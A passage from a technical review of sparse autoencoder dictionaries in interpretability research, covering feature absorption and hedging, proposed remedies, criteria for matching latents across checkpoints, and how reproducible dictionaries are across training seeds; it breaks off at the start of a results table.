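This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ increases, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that this kind of argument compares dictionaries only within one family and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

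TopK dictionaries have no sparsity penalty, but their limit of k active latents also encourages absorption. An absorbing dictionary uses one latent where a faithful one uses two, so it can use another latent to reduce the error elsewhere. The features in the example are orthogonal, so absorption doesn't depend on superposition in the network.

Real features vary in strength and seldom form a perfect hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues added both complications to toy models and found partial absorption, in which a latent can understate a feature without dropping to zero. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent dropped from 1 to 0.22 on a typical input with both features, and to zero if the general feature was somewhat weaker than usual. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 on inputs with both.

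### How much absorption there is

To measure absorption, researchers need to know when a latent should have been active. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of tokens, for which the right answer is known. They trained a probe for each letter and looked for the latents that best predicted that letter. If adding another latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the letter as split and included that latent.

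They then collected the tokens the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's latents activated. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much removing each active latent would worsen the model's spelling. They counted the token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and its effect was clearly larger than all the others. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

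Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones for Gemma 2 2B. The average rate reached about 0.35 and was higher for wider dictionaries and for those with fewer active latents per token. First-letter latents in sparse dictionaries gave few false alarms but missed many cases, while those in dense dictionaries did the reverse. Someone using such a latent to monitor a model would therefore need to test it on inputs that should activate it, as well as reading the inputs that do.

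The rate varies so much between models that measuring it on one does not reliably predict it for another. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of the same size for three models and found average rates of 19% for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, 15% for a layer of Llama-3-8B, and less than 1% for a layer of Qwen3-8B.

The measure probably misses some absorption, because it doesn't count latents that are only weakened or cases in which several latents share the missing information. Its false positive rate is unknown. The researchers set its thresholds by hand, and it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

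A more basic problem is that the reference is a supervised probe, which may not match the model's own units. The probe can read "starts with S" from the activation for "short" even if the model has no single feature that is active on all tokens starting with S. If the model stored the spelling of "short" as part of its feature for that word, the dictionary would describe the model correctly and the gap would come from the researcher's label. The removal experiments show that the probe's direction affects spelling, but they don't establish which units the model uses.

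### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse with width, but smaller dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if a dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, a latent can mix in part of a correlated feature.

The two features from the absorption example also illustrate hedging. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent for them and no constants. If its decoder vector is w₁, the dictionary misses feature 2 completely, and the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting the decoder vector 22.5 degrees towards w₂ lowers the error to 0.059, the minimum for a single latent, but the latent then represents neither feature exactly.

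The tilt slightly increases the L1 sparsity penalty, from 0.30 to 0.32, so the penalty can't be its cause. Hedging reduces the reconstruction error when there are too few latents, while absorption reduces the sparsity penalty when there are enough latents to reconstruct both features. Hedging also changes the general latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption changes only its encoder.

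Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. In the toy models of *Feature Hedging*, when two features were negatively correlated, the latent for the first also learned a negative component of the second. When the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone, a strong enough sparsity penalty removed the mixture. The penalty didn't help with hierarchical features, because the more specific feature occurs only on inputs where the latent would be active anyway.

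To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained dictionaries on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and continued training for another 250 million. They also continued training the original dictionaries without adding latents. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder vector should lose that component. The old decoder vectors moved along the new latents' directions more than along random ones. The effect was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer but was still present at 65,536. Adding latents therefore changed what the existing latents represented, even though the network had not changed.

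Whether a mixed latent is an error depends on what the dictionary is supposed to recover. Shi and colleagues note that a network may itself merge correlated features. A latent that reproduces such a merger would not match the researcher's list of features, but it would describe the network accurately.

### Remedies and their costs

Matryoshka dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by training several dictionaries nested inside one another. The smallest might consist of the first 2,000 latents, the next of the first 8,000, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and the total loss is the sum of their losses. In the two-feature example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general latent. If that latent is inactive when both features are present, the smallest dictionary's average error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Unless the sparsity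 penalty is large, this added error outweighs the reduction in sparsity penalty from absorption.

However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, which encourages hedging. In the example, the smallest dictionary does better still by tilting its latent towards feature 2. *Feature Hedging* therefore describes Matryoshka training as reducing absorption but increasing hedging. Adjusting the weight of each inner loss can improve the balance, but both problems remain. Martin-Linares and Ling add that the extra reconstructions take computing time and that the method doesn't guarantee the same latents in every training run.

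Jin and colleagues keep a single dictionary and add a consistency penalty, C²R, for latents with similar decoder vectors. For each latent, the method finds the other latent whose decoder vector is most similar. It then computes

ρ² × (‖z₁‖₂ + ‖z₂‖₂)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors, with negative values set to zero. Each ‖z‖₂ is the square root of the sum of one latent's squared strengths over a whole batch of inputs. The ordinary L1 penalty looks at each input separately and can't register that a latent is active on some cases of a feature but not on others.

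In a batch of 100 inputs with the same proportions as before, 20 have feature 1 alone and 10 have both features. The total L1 penalty is 40 for the faithful dictionary and 34 for the absorbing one. The sum of the two batch norms instead favors the faithful dictionary, with √30 + √10 ≈ 8.6 compared with √20 + √20 ≈ 8.9 for the absorbing one. The factor ρ² strengthens this preference because it is 0 for the faithful dictionary, whose decoder vectors are at right angles, and ½ for the absorbing one.

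A small amount of absorption can lower the sum of the batch norms, so the norms don't always discourage partial absorption. Jin and colleagues derived the condition under which more absorption always raises the sum, and found that it held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they checked. The exceptions were mostly pairs with little absorption.

The comparison used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries with 65,536 latents, and five training runs for each method. The baseline was Batch TopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input. The output score in the table measures how well replacing the original activations with the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, and a perfect score is 1.

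| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |

Matryoshka training removed about four fifths of the measured absorption but slightly worsened the output score. C²R removed about two thirds without worsening the score. The differences in splitting are too small to be informative, because the confidence intervals overlap. Doubling the C²R penalty from its chosen strength reduced absorption further but began to harm the reconstruction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also suppress distinct features with similar directions.

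*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns narrower latents to a parent latent and allows them to be active only when the parent is active. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the general latent must be active on "short" whenever the specific one is. The loss also trains the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the activations without the lower ones, as in a Matryoshka dictionary.

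Defining parents and children by activity alone does not guarantee a meaningful hierarchy. In one of Cao and colleagues' trees, a latent for times and days was weakly active on the words "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those words qualified as its child. The researchers therefore also require the parent's decoder vector to point towards the child's concept, whose direction they estimate with a probe. By this stricter test, Tree SAEs contained substantially more parent-child pairs than the other dictionaries.

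On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs performed roughly as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on splitting and absorption and reconstructed the activations more accurately. They did better than Matryoshka dictionaries at a smaller size and about equally well at a larger one. Their main drawback is a large number of dead latents, which are never active. A child latent can be active only when its parent is, and periodically moving dead children to parents that are active more often only partly solved the problem.

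All these measurements share the limits of the first-letter test. A low absorption rate shows that general letter latents have fewer gaps relative to a probe, but not that the hierarchy in the dictionary is the one the network uses.

### When the text changes but the network does not

Absorption and hedging both depend on how often features occur together. Refitting a dictionary on different text can therefore change a latent even when the network's features stay the same. Suppose a researcher trains one dictionary on text with the proportions used so far, and another on text where feature 1 occurs alone on 10% of inputs and together with feature 2 on 20%. Feature 1 is equally common in both texts, and the network represents each feature in the same direction in both.

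If feature absorption occurs in both dictionaries, the general latent does not activate on a third of feature 1's cases in the first text and two thirds in the second. If each dictionary has only one latent for the two features, the best decoder vector is 22.5 degrees from w₁ for the first text and 38 degrees for the second. A researcher who compared these two latents would find that their directions differ by about 15 degrees and could mistake this for directional drift in the network.

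This is an inference from the loss, and the closest test is a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues. They trained dictionaries on four features at right angles to each other, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. In the new dictionary, the common feature's latent was inactive whenever that rarer feature was present, while the latents for the other two features were as accurate as before. The experiment doesn't show whether the same change would noticeably affect dictionaries for a language model.

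Running two checkpoints on the same text rules out the text as the cause of such a difference, but the network can still change which features occur together. If the later checkpoint has learned a new feature for "short", a refitted "starts with S" latent may fail to fire on that word, even though the network's "starts with S" feature is still active there. Checking the old direction, or a probe for "starts with S", on those inputs would help show whether the feature is missing from the network's activations or only from the new dictionary's description of them.

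## When two features count as the same

Researchers need a rule for when two latents count as the same before they can say whether a feature found at one checkpoint is still there at the next. Papers use at least five such rules. A pair of latents can satisfy one and fail another, so a reported rate of agreement means little without the rule used to calculate it.

### Five criteria

The most common criterion compares the directions of two latents' decoder vectors, d and d′. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which equals the dot product d·d′ when both have length 1. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) follows Leask and colleagues in counting a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. In a layer with 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so chance rarely produces a match.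 The threshold is still loose, because it allows an angle of almost 46 degrees. Two latents that both match a third can therefore be at right angles to each other.

Cosine similarity can be computed from the dictionaries' weights alone, so it takes little compute. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) prefers decoder vectors to encoder vectors for finding redundant latents, because the encoder works as a gate while the decoder vector carries the content a latent adds. But cosine similarity doesn't test whether two latents are active on the same tokens, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out.

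A second criterion is activation on the same inputs. If the two latents have strengths h and h′ on an input, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define their activation similarity as

E[hh′] / √(E[h²] E[h′²])

where E is the average over inputs. The result is 1 if the strengths are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. Both networks must process the same inputs, but they can have different widths. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, relax this measure. They collect the network's activations where each latent is strongest and compute how far one weighted set of points would have to move to become the other. Two latents can then be close even if they respond to different tokens, as long as the network represents those tokens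 similarly.

Latents can also share a verbal description. To score a description, researchers have a language model use it to predict the latent's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses fuzzing, in which the model sees texts with marked tokens and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent, and the score is an AUROC. Scoring one latent's description against the other's activity would be a stricter comparison than checking whether the two descriptions sound alike.

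To compare effects, a researcher subtracts a latent's contribution hd from the activation, runs the later layers, and records the change δ in the output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, counts two effects as the same if

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where the sums run over test images. A second effect that points the same way at half the size just passes.

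The last criterion compares groups of latents by subspace, the set of all weighted sums of a group's decoder vectors. For example, one dictionary might have latents along three perpendicular axes, and another might have decoder vectors (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No cosine between the two dictionaries exceeds ⅔, so no latent has a match at 0.7, yet both groups span the same three dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in language models, where individual latents did not recur but their subspace did. Large subspaces need a baseline, because one that covers 60% of a layer's dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of a random vector.

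### One partner or several

One-to-one matching gives each latent one partner in the other dictionary, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Many-to-one matching pairs each latent with its most similar counterpart, even if another latent has already taken it. Gerasimov and colleagues use many-to-one matching because it takes less compute and describes each latent separately. The choice hardly mattered for their dictionaries, which had equal sizes and different seeds. Both methods matched 97.8% of the latents that either one matched.

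The choice matters more when latents split. In the earlier punctuation example, the latents for commas, full stops and question marks each have a cosine of 0.93 with the general latent of the smaller dictionary. Many-to-one matching pairs all three with that general latent, while one-to-one matching pairs only one of them with it and leaves the others with poor partners or none. Many-to-one matching also reveals latents that are matched too often. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that one latent in a dictionary for GPT-2 small was the nearest match for 8 of 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

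Suvorikova and colleagues allow partial matches. They weight each latent by its energy, the average of its squared strength, and find a way to distribute one dictionary's energy over the other's latents with little mismatch. In two dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories, about 99% of the energy of a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a single latent in the other dictionary. That amount made up only 55% of the receiving latent's energy, an asymmetry that would be hidden by calling the two latents "the same".

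### Three hard cases

Suppose further training rotates every feature direction by 90 degrees and rotates the weights that read those directions in the same way. The later layers receive the same information, so the network's behaviour doesn't change. If the dictionary rotates with the network, its latents keep the same activity, descriptions and effects, but each decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0 with its original.

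If the feature directions rotate by 90 degrees between two checkpoints, a "French" probe from the earlier checkpoint would miss French text completely and could also raise false alarms. With "French", "dog" and "question" spaced 120 degrees apart, the probe would now read 0.87 for either "question" or "dog", depending on the direction of the rotation. A researcher could estimate the rotation from inputs that both checkpoints have processed and undo it before comparing directions. A monitor that uses the old probe would need the same correction.

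A high cosine similarity can also be misleading. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that decoder vectors tend to stay near their random starting values during training. If two dictionaries have the same starting values, their vectors might therefore point in similar directions partly for that reason.

If absorption moves a share φ of a general latent's energy to a more specific latent, the general latent keeps its direction, but its activation similarity with a faithful latent falls to √(1 − φ). In the earlier example, where the latent missed a third of its cases, the similarity is 0.82. A latent that missed half of its cases would score 0.71 and still count as the same feature under an activation similarity threshold of 0.7.

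The specific latent, by contrast, is active on the same inputs as before, but its decoder vector now includes part of the general feature, which lowers its cosine to 0.71. The two latents still span the original plane, so comparing subspaces would not reveal the change. A description of the specific latent might not reveal it either, because descriptions are written from examples on which the latent is active.

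A network can also keep a feature's direction and activation but change its read-out. Early in training, the later layers might use "French" to predict more French words, and after fine-tuning they might use it to start an English translation. If the later layers act as a fixed linear map J, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity of two latents' effects is

(activation similarity) × cos(Jd, Jd′)

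Between checkpoints, J itself can change, so even identical latents can have different effects.

This can also happen within one network. Two decoder vectors can have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and exactly opposite effects if they share a large component that doesn't affect the later layers and have small, opposite components that do.

The table summarises the results of applying the criteria to the three cases. The middle column gives results for the general latent, except in the last row, which compares the pair.

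| Criterion | Directions and readers rotated | One third of cases absorbed | Later layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Different (cosine 0) | Same (cosine 1) | Same |
| Activation | Same | Partly the same (0.82) | Same |
| Description | Same | Probably the same | Same |
| Effect | Same | Different (error about 0.33) | Different |
| Subspace | Usually different | Same | Same |

None of the five criteria implies all the others, because for each one, at least one column shows agreement on it and disagreement on another. Direction and activation can give opposite results within one dictionary. Two latents can have the same decoder vector but never be active together if one handles weak occurrences of a feature and the other handles strong ones.

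### Geometric match and causal effect

Li tested how often features that match in direction also have the same effect, using dictionaries for two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three settings. Among one-to-one pairs whose decoder and encoder cosines were both above 0.7, between 59% and 89% passed the effect test, depending on the setting, and no other pairs passed.

The reason is partly arithmetic. Li also compares what two latents add at the layer itself, where the error is

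1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ the activation similarity, and r the ratio of the latents' overall strengths. The best possible r gives an error of 1 − c²ρ², so a cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of at least 0.51, and an error of 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Even a perfect cosine isn't enough, since none of 640 pairs passed when Li kept every decoder vector but exchanged the encoders among the latents.

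The comparison at the layer predicted the result of the effect test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so for two dictionaries of one frozen network, it can screen most pairs without running the later layers. It can't fully replace the effect test, because one pair repeatedly passed at the layer and failed at the output, with errors of 0.18 and 0.45 on new images. The screen is less reliable between checkpoints, since the later layers may have changed.

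Bal's July 2026 audit examined the gap in a toy network with known features. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them. Bal trained a good TopK dictionary with k = 4 and a poor one with k = 13. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. For each feature, Bal then tested whether the matched latent was active on 500 inputs containing only that feature.

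In the good dictionary, all 22 features counted as recovered, but two of the matched latents were never active, despite cosines above 0.999. In the poor dictionary, 18 features counted as recovered, and three of those had inactive matches. The abstract's figure of "up to 77%" for the poor dictionary comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 matches were inactive. Only one of those 17 had reached the 0.90 threshold, so the figure mostly counts features that were not recovered in the first place.

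All five failures in the later run had the same cause. The network stored some features as opposite pairs, and the dictionary used one latent for each pair. The latent was active for the feature that pointed in its direction and inactive for the other, whose cosine with the latent was close to −1. Because the matching ignored the sign, that second feature counted as a near-perfect match. A signed cosine would have rejected all five, so the result is a stronger argument against ignoring the sign than against cosine matching in general.

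A latent that fails to detect a feature can still be useful for steering it. Subtracting the silent latents' decoder vectors raised the output for the unmatched side of the pair at least 143 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

Evidence from language models is limited. In Bal's test on GPT-2 small, only seven of the 83 concepts reached a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matched latents was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a simpler kind of feature. It examined 2,872 latents from Llama Scope (a collection of dictionaries for a Llama model) whose decoder vectors each closely matched the vector of a single token. Every latent was active on its token at least once, and removing the latent lowered the token's output score in 88.3%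 of cases. But requiring a latent to be active only once is a lenient test that wouldn't reveal absorption.

### Descriptions of random networks

A convincing description of a feature doesn't show that the network learned that feature. Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Scores were near chance in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

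The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still receive a consistent vector for each word, and their activations preserve some of that structure. A latent that responds to "dog" is easy to describe correctly even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Two latents described as "the word dog" may therefore match because both networks were given the same text, not because training produced the same feature.

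Korznikov and colleagues tested the dictionary instead. They used a trained language model but held parts of the dictionary at or near random values. These constrained dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary dictionaries. A good overall score for editing therefore doesn't show that the individual latents are units of the network.

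Li's test of individual pairs was more discriminating than the overall scores. In each setting, 3,200 pairs matched an ordinary latent with one from a dictionary with random decoder vectors, and none passed. Distinguishing random vectors from learned ones is a modest requirement, since a random direction is unlikely to come close to a particular learned one, but the overall scores don't reliably meet it.

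### Choosing a criterion

A researcher can reuse a label only if the latent is active on the inputs the label covers, such as a varied collection of French texts. Bal recommends first checking how often the latent is active when the feature is present, which takes only one pass through the encoder. The label can remain correct after a rotation if the researcher refits the dictionary.

A monitor has to work on the new activations with its old direction and threshold. Finding a matching latent in a refitted dictionary doesn't show that the monitor will work, as the rotation example demonstrates. Running the unchanged monitor on the new checkpoint's activations for labelled inputs tests this directly. Detection doesn't depend on whether later layers now use the feature differently.

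To support a claim about mechanism, such as that the "French" feature makes the model choose French words, a researcher has to change the feature at both checkpoints and compare the effects. Shi and colleagues set a higher standard for a full explanation, which must also predict the results of interventions that the researcher did not use to develop it. A shared subspace supports the weaker claim that the same region of activation space matters, even if the dictionaries divide it into different latents.

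## Whether a dictionary can be reproduced

The baseline for comparing dictionaries across checkpoints is the agreement between dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint from different seeds. Suppose that 60% of the latents in a dictionary for an early checkpoint have a match in a dictionary for a late one. If two dictionaries for the early checkpoint also share only 60% of their latents, the comparison gives no evidence that the network changed.

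### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this baseline for several language models. Their dictionaries differed only in their seeds, with the same training data in the same order. They paired latents one-to-one by encoder vectors and again by decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

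Training more dictionaries slowly reduces the share of latents that have no partner in another dictionary. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no partner in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline in this share levelled off above zero.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary responded to something else, and their similarity was only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore miss interpretable latents that appear in another, although latents that recurred in more dictionaries had better descriptions on average.

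Paulo and Belrose also warn that using the same seed can lead researchers to overestimate how well dictionaries agree. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, used the same seed for every dictionary, so an earlier success in matching latents between layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on shared starting weights. Shared starting weights could also inflate agreement between dictionaries trained on different checkpoints.

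### A probability for each latent

An overall share doesn't show which latents will recur. To estimate this for individual latents, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. They picked one dictionary as the anchor and checked each of its latents against the other 95. The estimated reappearance probability of latent i is

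p̂ᵢ = (number of other dictionaries that contain a match for latent i) / 95

where a match is a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. A latent with matches in 76 dictionaries has a p̂ of 0.8.

The mean p̂ was about 0.75, so a researcher should expect to find about 75% of the latents again in one new dictionary. But a large group of latents recurred in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The paper calls a latent stable if its p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In its comparison of dictionary types, 52% of the latents in this setting were stable and 10% were unstable.

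If 8,500 stable latents each had a reappearance probability of exactly 0.95, about 430 of them would be absent from a new dictionary for the same network. So if one stable latent disappears between two checkpoints, that is weak evidence that the network changed. The evidence is much stronger if the latent is absent from three new dictionaries with different seeds, because only about one of the 8,500 would be absent from all three by chance.

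To test how much the unstable latents matter, the researchers removed groups of latents from the reconstruction. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents barely changed how much of the variance the dictionary explained and made the model's next-token predictions only slightly worse. Removing the stable latents did much more damage. Lower frequency can't explain this difference, because the unstable groups accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations in total.

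Stable and unstable latents also had different kinds of descriptions. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Many descriptions scored well even for a GPT-2 with random weights, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia, but very few of that GPT-2's latents recurred.

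### One plane, many pairs of axes

A latent may fail to recur because the new dictionary leaves out part of the activation space, or because it represents the same part with different latents. The second case is like locating a point on a floor using different axes. A point three steps east and one step north of a corner is also 2.83 steps north-east plus 1.41 steps south-east of it. Both descriptions are exact and use two numbers. Similarly, two dictionaries could learn different pairs of directions that span the same plane.

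Sparsity determines which pair is learned if the points lie mostly along a few lines. If most points were due east or due north of the corner, the first pair would usually need only one active latent per point, and the second would need two. But if the points are spread evenly over the floor, neither pair is sparser, and which one is learned can depend on the random start of training.

On a flat floor, north-east has a cosine of 0.71 with east, which is just enough for a match. In three dimensions, as in the earlier example, the cosines between the new axes and the old ones can all fall below that threshold.

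Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Measured by effective rank, the decoder vectors of the unstable latents occupied 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large groups of stable latents. The main directions of the unstable group in one dictionary also described the unstable group in another dictionary well.

The researchers then built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features independent directions and placed the other 20 in a shared plane. The latents for the first 80 recurred almost every time, but those for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. This shows that a choice between equivalent axes is enough to produce unstable latents. The paper acknowledges that the example doesn't show that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

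A shared subspace also doesn't mean that a combination of latents from one dictionary can replace a latent from another. Li tested this on image networks by fitting a weighted sum of all the latents in one dictionary to the contribution of a single latent in another. Of the 544 to 2,048 latents in each setting that had no close one-to-one match, at most 11 had a sum that passed the effect test. A likely reason is that a latent's encoder determines when it is active, so two dictionaries can span the same directions but divide the inputs differently. Li's dictionaries used an L1 penalty, so the result may not carry over to the TopK dictionaries for GPT-2.

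### When the most important latents do not recur

The removal experiments on GPT-2 suggest that the latents that matter most are the ones that recur. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an exception for the 50 latents whose removal most harmed a model's predictions. In five language models, including GPT-2, between 5% and 11% of these latents recurred in another dictionary, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents.

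They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few neurons, often on the first token of a text. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. One latent pointing in that direction could reconstruct this part of the activation, but so could two latents on opposite sides of it, each at 60 degrees to it. If each had a strength of 10, their sideways parts would cancel and together they would produce a strength of 10 along the direction. Many other combinations also work, so each seed leads to a different one.

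This also explains why removing such a latent does so much harm. Its partner's sideways part no longer cancels, which distorts the rest of the activation. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models. Removing only the sideways parts of the top 50 latents caused 88% to 100% of the original damage. A latent can therefore seem important because of how the dictionary divides up a direction, rather than because the network has a corresponding feature.

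TopK does not prevent this, because it limits only the number of active latents. An L1 penalty grows with their total strength, which is 20 for the two latents in the example and 10 for the single one. When the researchers added a small L1 penalty to TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, recurrence among the top 50 latents rose from 6% to 95%, and reconstruction barely changed. But the dictionaries did not switch to a single latent for the dominant direction. The number of latents partly aligned with it rose from 65 to about 1,300, and most of them now recurred.

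Removing the dominant direction before training also made the top latents reproducible. But across all latents, recurrence remained between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain only a small part of the disagreement between seeds. The latents responsible made up about 1% of those in use, so this result is compatible with the weak average effect Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable latents. Gerasimov's team also rescaled the activations before training, and Delisle and Tan report that normalization can reduce the problem.

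### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether a single dictionary can be used to predict which latents will recur. The researchers trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of k, the number of latents that can be active at once. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries. About 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256.

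Many latents were dead at k = 256, but this explains only part of the collapse. About 16% of the active latents were stable. Setting a separate matching threshold for each k, based on how similar unrelated latents were, also left a large gap. The study rules these out as full explanations but doesn't establish the cause.

For k = 64, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish stable latents from unstable ones using six measurements from one dictionary. It reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for a classifier that used only how often each latent was active. The best single measurement, with an AUROC of 0.816, was neighbor crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. These scores exclude rarely active latents and those that recurred in only one of the two other dictionaries, so they don't measure how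 well the classifier handles intermediate cases.

Crowded latents recurred across runs more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. They thought every run would learn an isolated direction, because no nearby direction could replace it, and that different runs would learn different directions in a crowded region.

A crowded latent might find a match just because many vectors lie nearby. The researchers tested this by randomly rotating the other dictionary, which preserves the angles between its latents but destroys any real correspondence with the first dictionary. After the rotation, crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance. They also compared when the latents were active. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best matches had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest for the most crowded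 latents.

These controls count against one explanation of the result, drawn from the work on reproducible subspaces. If every dictionary places many latents in the same region, a latent there could have a partner within the threshold even if the two represent different things. But such partners should not be active on the same tokens. The researchers' other explanation is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every dictionary represents, while isolated latents arise by chance from the random initialization. They did not test this by intervening on the model, so it remains a conjecture.

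Crowded latents can be stable even if unstable ones share a subspace. A latent is crowded when its nearest neighbors are close to it, but a group of latents can share a small subspace without any of them being close together, for example if they lie along perpendicular axes.

The classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models as on Pythia-70M. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the measurements and 0.414, which is worse than guessing, when they didn't. A classifier trained on GPT-2 itself scored 0.823. The original classifier also did poorly when they trained it on dictionaries at 50 million tokens of training and applied it to the same dictionaries at a billion. A researcher would therefore still need to train at least one similar dictionary from several seeds, for a similar time.

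### Effects of data and sparsity

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well with far less training data than it needs for its latents to be reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained on 25 million tokens came close to the reference in reconstruction. But with BatchTopK, the share of latents that matched the reference by the strict encoder-and-decoder criterion was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. With an L1 penalty, the share rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million.

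These numbers do not measure stability across seeds, because the dictionaries probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three examples of matched latents in the paper, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the seeds differed. Two dictionaries trained on the full 500 million tokens would not match perfectly either, so their agreement would be a fairer standard than 100%.

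More training data doesn't guarantee that two dictionaries will agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that they converge if, among other conditions, training finds the best dictionary and only one such dictionary exists. If several are equally good, as in the floor example, more data doesn't make one of them the best. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, where the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8% as the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens.

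The way a dictionary enforces sparsity also affects how reproducible it is. The table shows some of their results for the same layer of GPT-2. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
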